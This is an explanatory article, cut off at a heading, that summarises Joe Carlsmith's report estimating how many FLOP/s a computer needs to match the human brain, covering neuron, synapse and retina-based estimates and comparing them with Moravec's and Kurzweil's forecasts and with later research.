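# Joe Carlsmith's report on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain

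## What the report asks and what it concludes

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* is a book-length report on how fast a computer must be to do what a human brain does, given the right program. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published it in September 2020. It measures speed in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic steps a computer carries out each second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion) is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. These figures express his degrees of belief and assume the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create.

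The project began with arguments that Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had put to the organisation. Open Philanthropy made grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, so it wanted a view on "AI timelines", or when such AI might arrive. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, built on the arguments, talked to more than 30 experts, most of them in neuroscience, and wrote a much broader report than Amodei had suggested. He asks readers not to attribute his conclusions to Amodei.

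### FLOP/s and the machines that supply them

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10^18 FLOP.

Besides doing arithmetic, a computer must store information and move it to the right place in time, and Carlsmith's understanding is that these needs often limit AI and brain modelling more than arithmetic does. Eugene Izhikevich's large brain simulation, for example, had to regenerate its simulated anatomy at every time step because he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections. The report assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units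 busy, but not absurdly large amounts, since with unlimited memory a program could look up every answer in a giant table and hardly calculate at all. The estimate therefore doesn't show which actual machines could match a person, because a machine rated at 10^15 FLOP/s might still be unable to store enough data or move it fast enough.

For scale, Carlsmith pointed to two machines of the time. The V100, an Nvidia chip much used for AI, cost about $10,000 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, cost about $1 billion and performed about 4×10^17. On paper, ten V100s already matched his 10^15 figure in 2020, and Fugaku exceeded it by a factor of 400. Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, began shipping in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. A single Rubin chip performs 4×10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, four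 times the 10^15 figure, according to the specifications in Wccftech's *Nvidia Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Reaching his upper figure of 10^21 FLOP/s would take 2,500 Fugakus.

### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith is looking for a number F such that F FLOP/s is enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs. His examples are reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, taking up to a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average referee, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours. F only has to match one ordinary brain, not cover every human talent at once, and the machine doesn't have to be conscious or have moral standing. Carlsmith calls a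 program that matches the brain's performance in this way a "task-functional model".

The evidence can show that a given amount of computing power is enough, but it is much harder to show that it is the minimum. The report explains why with an analogy. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one bridge of this kind exists, so they study it. They can count its bricks or, if it is made of steel, try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, they learn only that some number of bricks, such as 100,000, is enough. A better design might need half as many, and studying the existing bridge would not show whether such a design is possible.

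Throughout the report, showing that some amount of computing power is enough doesn't show that it is necessary. If a model of the brain performs the brain's tasks at 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. But if a very detailed model needed 10^21, the tasks themselves might still need less, because a more efficient program might also do them. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, expected this gap to be small in at least some cases, because he thought the brain performs some tasks nearly optimally, using most of its resources. If he is right, facts about the brain are more direct evidence of the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

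People also ask how many FLOP/s the brain is "equivalent" to. This is a different question from the report's main one, though the two sound alike. Like asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, it is unclear unless the person asking specifies what they want to know. Carlsmith identifies four groups of possible meanings and finds problems with each.

It might mean the fewest FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. This is closest to the report's own question, but the answer depends on how efficient a program can be in principle, and one working brain is poor evidence about that limit.

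The computing power needed to match the brain might mean the fewest FLOP/s for a program that does the brain's tasks in a brain-like way. Requiring the program to copy every molecule is surely too strict. Requiring it to copy only the division of labour between the two hemispheres, with any method allowed inside them, seems too loose, and there is no obvious place to stop in between. Appealing to "the brain's algorithm" does not help, since even a simple computer can be described at several levels. A copy of a MOS 6502 microprocessor playing Donkey Kong could reproduce its transistors, its logic gates, or only its overall architecture. Carlsmith borrows a useful check from Christiano, which is that any definition, when applied to a V100 GPU, should give the 10^14 FLOP/s that the V100 actually performs. Simulating a V100 transistor by transistor would take far more than that, so a definition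 that requires copying the lowest level fails this check.

A third meaning adds a condition about how the system comes to exist. It is the FLOP/s of a system that human engineers, a particular training method, or a search like evolution could find. Carlsmith's favourite version is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do these tasks will actually use, because it matters most for timelines. Estimating it, though, requires knowing a good deal about research that has not happened yet.

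The last option is to use analogies with computers, such as "operations per second in the brain". But it is unclear what counts as an operation. It could be the opening or closing of a pore in a neuron's membrane, or a signal passing between neurons, and the first happens far more often than the second. A more promising version is the number of FLOP/s needed to do any useful task that an ideal programmer could get the brain to do. This version does well on the V100 check, but it requires distinguishing between programming a brain and rebuilding it. Carlsmith thinks this may be possible but did not try to do it.

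Carlsmith finds none of these satisfying, so he doesn't claim to identify a single amount of computing power equivalent to the brain, and instead estimates what amounts would be enough to match it. In the appendix, he also gives probabilities for a narrower target, which he admits is a somewhat arbitrary choice. This target is a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse (the junction between two neurons), each with roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

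| FLOP/s such a model needs | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
| Above 10^21 | about 5% |

The median is around 10^15. The first two rows add up to only 45% because they cover programs that model every neuron and synapse, while the headline that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough covers any program that does the tasks. Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that modelling every neuron and synapse is overkill, and a program that skips some of them would need less computing power.

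### Running, training and the older forecasts

All of these figures are for running a finished system. Modern AI systems first have to be trained, which means running them many times on data or practice problems and adjusting them along the way. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, uses about 10^10 FLOP on one image, and training it took about 10^19, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games in training. So a computer may be fast enough to run a program as capable as a person but far too slow to train one.

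Carlsmith's purpose here differs from that of two well-known forecasters who also started from the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec scaled up from the retina and estimated the brain's capacity at 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second). He predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030, and thought that AI would follow closely. In the book chapter *Power and Presence* (1998), he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power", and he supported this with the history of AI. By his account, AI researchers worked with machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 and made almost no progress. Then the power available to them began to double every year, and programs started to read text and recognise speech.

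In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2×10^16 calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 would buy around 2023. He was not much worried about errors in the brain figure, because if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved the brain figure to 10^16 but kept the same year.

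Neither man thought that hardware was enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an article for Scientific American, he predicted that the software would be largely mastered by 2029. Moravec separated training from use. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would do the learning once and copy the result into every robot.

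Moravec's hardware forecast has held up rather well. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, a V100 reached his figure in 2020, at ten times the $1,000 he had in mind. Kurzweil's date of 2023 looks early, since a Rubin data-centre chip offers a fifth of his figure at 16-bit precision. Moravec was wrong about how much people would spend. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate a human when real humans were plentiful, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers. In 2020 Carlsmith cited the chip-industry analysts Khan and Mann as saying that training one leading system can cost $100 million.

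Carlsmith does not predict when AI will match the brain. In 2020 he thought that enough FLOP/s to match the brain were probably already available, but that the question of when someone would use them to do so was "still wide open". His estimate is meant to help calculate how much computation it would take to train a brain-sized system, since training a system consists largely of running it. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was building a forecast based on that relationship.

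### What is known about the brain

The brain contains about 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron typically receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called the axon, which meets other neurons at synapses. The brain has somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. The expected size of this effect is the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is one of the main ways the brain learns. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and much of his arithmetic involves counting them.

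That much is textbook material, but outside the parts of the brain that deal directly with the senses and movement, neuroscientists do not know what task most circuits perform. This makes it very hard to tell whether a simplified model of a circuit has left out anything that matters. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 nobody had a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Better instruments may not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 chip, where they could observe and alter anything they liked. They found structure in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

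Because so little is settled, experts' views depend heavily on where they start. Some of those Carlsmith spoke to started from simple models that have had some success and wanted a strong reason to add anything, while others started from the full biochemical complexity of the cell and wanted a strong reason to leave anything out. He could not tell how common each attitude is in the field, because his experts were not a representative sample. They were people willing to talk to him, often recommended by another expert, and he suspects that this selection favoured those sympathetic to lower estimates. He found no consensus, and his own probabilities were still shifting in the last stages of the work.

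Carlsmith uses four methods to estimate the computing power. The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain. The limit method estimates an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. The communication method uses the amount of information moving within the brain to infer how much computation is likely to go with it. In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he says he puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with his estimate of 10^15 in the middle.

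## Counting the brain's signals

The mechanistic method depends on leaving most of the brain's biology out. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote a 2008 roadmap for copying brains into computers, put the cost of tracking the states of the brain's protein complexes at about 10^27 FLOP/s. Tracking the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43. Carlsmith avoids these costs by modelling only the signals that pass between cells. Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect a task only by changing what the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets the outgoing signals right can summarise or ignore the rest. He splits the signalling into three parts and adds up their costs:

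Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard neuron signalling has two parts: the effect of a spike when it reaches a synapse, and the process that determines whether a neuron fires, which Carlsmith calls a firing decision.

### What a spike costs at a synapse

The synapse budget is a product of three factors:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

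The number of synapses follows from the usual estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The firing rate is more disputed. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. He went lower, mainly because spikes use energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie compared the energy a spike uses with the energy available to the cortex, and calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose values that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses, the average rose only to 0.94. By his figures, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes may pick up the most active cells and miss the rest. By one estimate, over 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. If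 Lennie is wrong and the true average is nearer 10, the top of the range rises tenfold.

At its simplest, simulating a spike through a synapse takes one FLOP, because a computer can add the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The arithmetic can also be less precise than a standard 32-bit FLOP. Most estimates of the information in a synaptic weight are around five bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

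Real synapses are more complicated than this. Some release their chemical signal less than 10% of the time when a spike arrives, though adding a random draw to the model probably takes little compute. The effect of a spike also rises and fades over several milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who has compared brains with electronic circuits, allowed 40 FLOP for this 20-millisecond response. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise the response or omit it. Carlsmith set his upper figure at 100 FLOP, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for anything missed.

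### When a neuron fires

Firing decisions can require as much computation as synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 times. This estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, while many simulations recompute the state of every neuron at least 1,000 times a second. The larger number of synapses and the more frequent neuron updates roughly cancel out, so the total depends on the choice of neuron model.

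| Neuron model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the simple unit of many AI networks, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, the classic equations for ion currents through a membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
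| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues, trained to imitate a detailed simulated neuron | about 2×10^7 | 1 ms | about 2×10^21 |

Carlsmith takes the first row as his low estimate, the second as a reasonable default and the third as his high estimate, which he expects is more than the brain's tasks require. His range for firing decisions is therefore the same as for synapses, 10^13 to 10^17. If a model can collect inputs over time and then work out all the spikes at once, as Paul Christiano suggested, the computing power required falls further.

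The evidence for simple models is decent but patchy. One fairly simple model predicted 96% of the spikes of a more detailed model to within 2 milliseconds. In a review of experiments on real pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the spikes that were predictable given the cells' variability. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do. No one knows how accurate a prediction has to be, either. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation, which someone could do quite well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

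### Learning and slower signals

The estimate should include learning because learning a new job is a task that brains perform. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP for learning each time a spike passes through a synapse, and thinks the amount actually needed may be negligible. Much of the physical change is slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appear or vanish over two weeks. Hebbian learning, which is faster, strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on its two sides, and takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run them, because every forward pass needs a backward pass of similar size.

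The 100 FLOP allowance also covers a more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, in which each synapse has several internal variables that change at different speeds. This helps a network store new memories without overwriting old ones. Researchers don't agree on how the brain learns, and Carlsmith counts this among the largest uncertainties in the method. Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has far more ion channels than synapses. Carlsmith accepts that the true figure could be higher, but he doesn't think uncertainty about learning makes a higher figure the best guess.

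Carlsmith accepts that some of the signals neuroscientists discuss less also matter to what the brain does, but doubts that they add much to an estimate already this large. Some involve glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions are failing and trigger a change in behaviour. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons near one to one, rather than the ten to one that textbooks long claimed, so even if a glial cell took as much computing power to model as a neuron, including glia would only roughly double the total. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% of the energy a neuron does, which also suggests a smaller role. Neuropeptides, larger signalling molecules that drift through the fluid between cells, act slowly and on whole groups of neurons. At some nerve endings, it may take 400 spikes to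 release a single packet of them.

Gap junctions are channels that let ions flow directly from one cell to the next in a fraction of a millisecond, and a model may have to update them at every time-step. With 1 ms steps, one gap junction would then take as much computation as a thousand ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second. Carlsmith leaves gap junctions out mainly because experts treat them as minor, which is weaker support than he has for leaving out glia or neuropeptides.

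Carlsmith's total is still 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The separate ranges for synapses, firing and learning all reach the same upper limit, but they don't confirm it independently, because he explains that he started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse and then checked which complications an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover.

### Time-steps, dendrites and higher figures

Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom, among others, count it for every synapse at every time-step. With 1 ms steps and one FLOP per synapse per step, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, before adding firing decisions or learning. Shorter steps require more, and some neurons are very precise. Cells in the owl's auditory system, for example, respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. Carlsmith replies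 that a program can skip a synapse when nothing happens there, and he regards the difficulty of doing so on present hardware as an engineering problem. At least one large simulation, in 2009, updated its synapses only when spikes arrived.

The simple neuron models treat dendrites as wires that carry inputs to the cell body, but real dendrites can combine inputs in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how much this adds to a neuron's computation. They fed random inputs into the synapses of a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer succeeded. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage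 as well as on the incoming chemical signal. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s to model one neuron. A brain of 10^11 neurons would then need about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range. He did not give the result much weight, partly because it was new and partly because a smaller network might do the same job. He also warned against inferring what a neuron can do from the computing power needed to predict it, since forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.

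Dario Amodei offered a more general reason to think that dendrites add little to the compute required. Much of what they do amounts to adding up a group of inputs and passing the sum through a non-linear function, such as a threshold. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more of these non-linear steps than it has inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per non-linear step. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,000 additions and one non-linear step, or 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each branch needs 110 FLOP and the cell body needs another 20 to combine the results, for a total of 1,120. Even with one non-linear step per input, the total would be only about eleven times what it is without dendrites.

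However, the toy sum counts computation for all 1,000 inputs at every time-step, while Carlsmith's main budget counts it only for spikes. At one spike per second per synapse, this neuron receives an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP. If a program must also recompute 100 branches every millisecond, they take at least 100 FLOP. Carlsmith acknowledges that dendrites could multiply his budget by 100 or 1,000 in this way, although many models use fewer branches and may not need to update them so often. Amodei's argument is a good answer to the idea that dendrites are vastly more complex than simple neurons, but it doesn't keep the total below 10^17.

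Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, later matched the simulated cell from the Beniaguev result with a much smaller model, the ELM neuron. It keeps about 20 internal values that fade at different speeds, and a small network updates them as inputs arrive. The ELM neuron reached the same accuracy threshold with about 50,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. A second version, which first adds up neighbouring inputs on each branch, needed about 8,000. This version did worse when the researchers ignored which inputs were neighbours, so the reduction seems to come from the tree structure, much as Amodei's argument would suggest.

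If each of the 8,000 parameters needs one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, about as in the seven-layer network, a neuron needs roughly 1.6×10^7 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 1.6×10^18 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the earlier figure but still 16 times Carlsmith's upper limit. This is probably too high, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, while about half of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses. If only the 10 to 20 billion neurons of the cortex need this much computation, they take 1.6×10^17 to 3.2×10^17 FLOP/s, just above his range.

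The simplest models did badly on this test. Spieler and colleagues found that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold, scored 0.912 at predicting spikes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good match required 0.991. So the simple model misses some of this cell's behaviour. But the cell is itself a simulation, and the score doesn't show whether a brain would perform any worse without the missing behaviour.

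Network experiments address that question a little more directly. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained networks of ELM neurons to add spoken digits and to predict text one character at a time. With the total number of parameters fixed, networks of moderately complex neurons performed better than networks with more but very simple neurons or fewer but very complex ones. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters on the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 with 25. Adding neurons of the same complexity also improved performance. Complex neurons may therefore be an efficient use of resources, but these results give no reason to think that a network of simpler ones couldn't do the same tasks.

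Simplified dendrite models can also run quickly. In *Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), the time to simulate a neuron stayed almost constant as the researchers added branches. However, their model leaves out most of the dendrites' local dynamics. Running time on parallel hardware also only roughly indicates the number of operations.

A whole brain would be a better test than a single cell. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduce known circuit dynamics, and simulations with simplified neurons that approach the size of a human brain. The larger simulations show that the hardware can handle the scale, but not that they would think or act like a person. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between processors, rather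 than processing power, as the main hardware limits for mammal-sized simulations. They consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful model needs.

Newer estimates by other researchers fall in the upper half of Carlsmith's range or above it. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses a central value of 10^16 FLOP/s, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17 depending on whether one counts only spikes across synapses or also includes dendrites, glia and slow chemical signals. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. They simulated small balls of connected neurons and propose that the brain stores and processes information in the repeating patterns these balls produce. The simulations they describe in most detail have only five or ten neurons, and extrapolating from these to a whole brain is largely conjecture,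 so their figure is much weaker evidence than the work on pyramidal cells.

### Redundancy and lower figures

The count could also be far too high, because the individual neuron may be the wrong unit. Neurons are noisy, and perhaps for that reason the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity tends to vary along only about ten dimensions. A program that could track those ten quantities directly might need far less computing power than one that models every cell. How much less is unclear, because even a few quantities can follow complicated rules. Carlsmith says this possibility would be at the top of his list for further work.

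Applying the same method to a computer chip shows how large the error could be. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith also cites a transistor-level simulation of the old 6502 microprocessor, which ran at about a thousandth of the original chip's speed on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster. Nobody knows whether synapses and spikes are the brain's equivalent of transistors. A simple neuron model could just as easily leave out something essential, which would make the estimate too low.

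Leaving out parts of the brain lowers the estimate less than one might expect. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and some people born without one reportedly have only mildly affected intelligence. But Carlsmith includes it in his estimate because it makes up only about 10% of the brain's volume, and tasks such as surgery or calligraphy may depend on it. Overall, he finds the reasons for a lower estimate more convincing than those for a higher one.

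Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, narrows the count to between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very cautious upper limit for running a human-level AI. That limit is close to the 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s of an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. His main reason is that a program does not need to copy the brain's wiring. For example, if the brain represents an idea by activating a few random neurons from a huge pool, a programmer could give the idea a serial number instead.

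One critic objected that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense grids of numbers, but most pairs of neurons are not connected. Filling the gaps with zeros and updating the whole grid 100 times a second would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. Even without the zeros, a model with 10^14 synapses would need about 100 such cards just to fetch its data from memory fast enough. Byrnes rejected a similar calculation by another commenter because it assumed that a chip needs one simulated neuron for each real one, and the same objection would apply here. The dispute therefore depends on whether the brain's algorithms can run in a form that suits a chip, and counting spikes cannot answer that question.

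## Scaling up from brain regions, energy limits and communication

The functional method avoids most of the questions about spikes and dendrites by starting from a job that a program can already do. It needs a part of the brain whose job and share of the whole brain are reasonably clear. Carlsmith concentrates on the retina, whose job is fairly clear, and the visual cortex, whose job is much less clear.

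### The retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its signals leave through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treated each fibre as reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

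10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. That is only 1,000 per neuron, and Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

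The result depends heavily on the scaling factor. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons, since the two tissues differ in structure. Carlsmith finds factors of 1,000 to 10,000 for neuron count, about 4,000 for energy use, 4,000 to 100,000 for mass or volume, and 100,000 to a million for synapses. Moravec's retina figure can therefore yield anything from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

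It also leaves out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and responding when a regular series of flashes skips one. Newer models aim to predict the ganglion cells' spikes, whatever computations produce them. Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, on recordings from primates. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, trained a three-layer network on salamander cells. Carlsmith used a 2019 version of the salamander work.

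Carlsmith calculates that the salamander network needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell and the primate network about 10^8. Modeling a million cells would therefore take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling the two models up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Predicting spike timing is harder than finding edges, which may explain part of the gap. But the computation per cell also depends on how many cells share a network, because most of the salamander network's computation happens in its first layer and extra cells add computation only to the last. With the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the network uses about 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith got 10^7 FLOP/s per cell by assuming that 2,500 cells share the network, and he admits he had no clear way to choose that number. He also points out that an image classifier can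 process much larger colour pictures, ten times a second, with about half the computation this network uses on a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. He suspects that the retina models use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

The published version of the salamander work bears on that suspicion. Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied the number of artificial cell types in the first two layers and found that the network needed at least eight per layer to come close to its best performance. The network also anticipated motion and responded to a skipped flash, although they had trained it only on natural scenes. So the model's size is less arbitrary than it looked in 2020, and the extra computation covers some of the functions that Moravec omitted. But they tested only one family of designs and were not trying to minimise the number of operations.

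Even a perfect estimate for the retina might give the wrong answer when scaled up to the whole brain. The cortex has denser connections and more feedback, and it probably changes more with experience, so modeling it could take more computation. Moravec, by contrast, argued that vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Carlsmith treats the network-based estimates as weak evidence that the brain might need more than the 10^17 at the top of his mechanistic range.

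### The visual cortex

Carlsmith compares the visual cortex with programs that classify images. One of these, EfficientNet-B2, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The right label is among its five best guesses 95% of the time, roughly the human score on the same test. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so running it at that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

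Carlsmith has to estimate how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of task. There is some basis for the comparison, because networks trained to classify images also predict activity in the visual cortex. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues used one to predict spikes in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and it accounted for about half of the variation that the image could explain. However, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in only about half of the monkey neurons they recorded, and in those it explained 28% on average. Multiplying the three figures (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5) suggests that the classifier accounts for about 7% of what V1 does. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements and to its position in a virtual maze.

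Carlsmith also has to decide how much bigger the classifier would have to be to match a person. Good scores on the standard test overstate what these programs could do in 2020. Their performance fell by 40% to 45% on a set of photographs designed to remove the usual biases in such collections. People can also probably recognise more than 10,000 kinds of object. A model that coped better with unfamiliar photographs used about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. In his highest case he multiplies by 1,000, a number he says he "basically just pulled" out of thin air.

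| Case | Share of visual cortex used for classifying | Increase needed to match people | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 1,000 times | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

Each range also reflects uncertainty about the size of the visual cortex, which Carlsmith puts at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. In the middle case, the enlarged classifier needs 10^12 FLOP/s and represents 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain.

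Carlsmith concludes from this only that his mechanistic range is probably not much too low. An estimate well above 10^17 would require that matching even 1% of V1 takes more than 1,000 times the computation of EfficientNet-B2. He finds that somewhat hard to believe, given how much the features inside these networks resemble those in the visual cortex. But the share of V1 that a network matches may not be a meaningful quantity. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question to which even a tiny fraction is not obviously a safe answer. The estimates also depend on the choice of task. A leading program for locating several objects in a picture used 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, and starting from it would raise every row of the table.

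Networks that predict brain activity may also be larger than necessary. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a large model of V4, a later visual area in macaques, and then compressed it. The compact versions had 5,000 times fewer parameters and predicted the neurons about as well. A network can use each parameter many times, so the number of operations need not fall by the same factor. Still, the result supports Carlsmith's suspicion that the first network to predict a neuron well may be a poor guide to how much compute the prediction requires.

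Other functional estimates are lower. Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, compared speech recognition and translation programs with the parts of the brain he thought did the same work, and got 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s. Kurzweil got 10^14 from a program that locates sounds. Carlsmith did not check these figures, and they depend on the same kind of guess about what share of the brain does the task.

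### The energy limit

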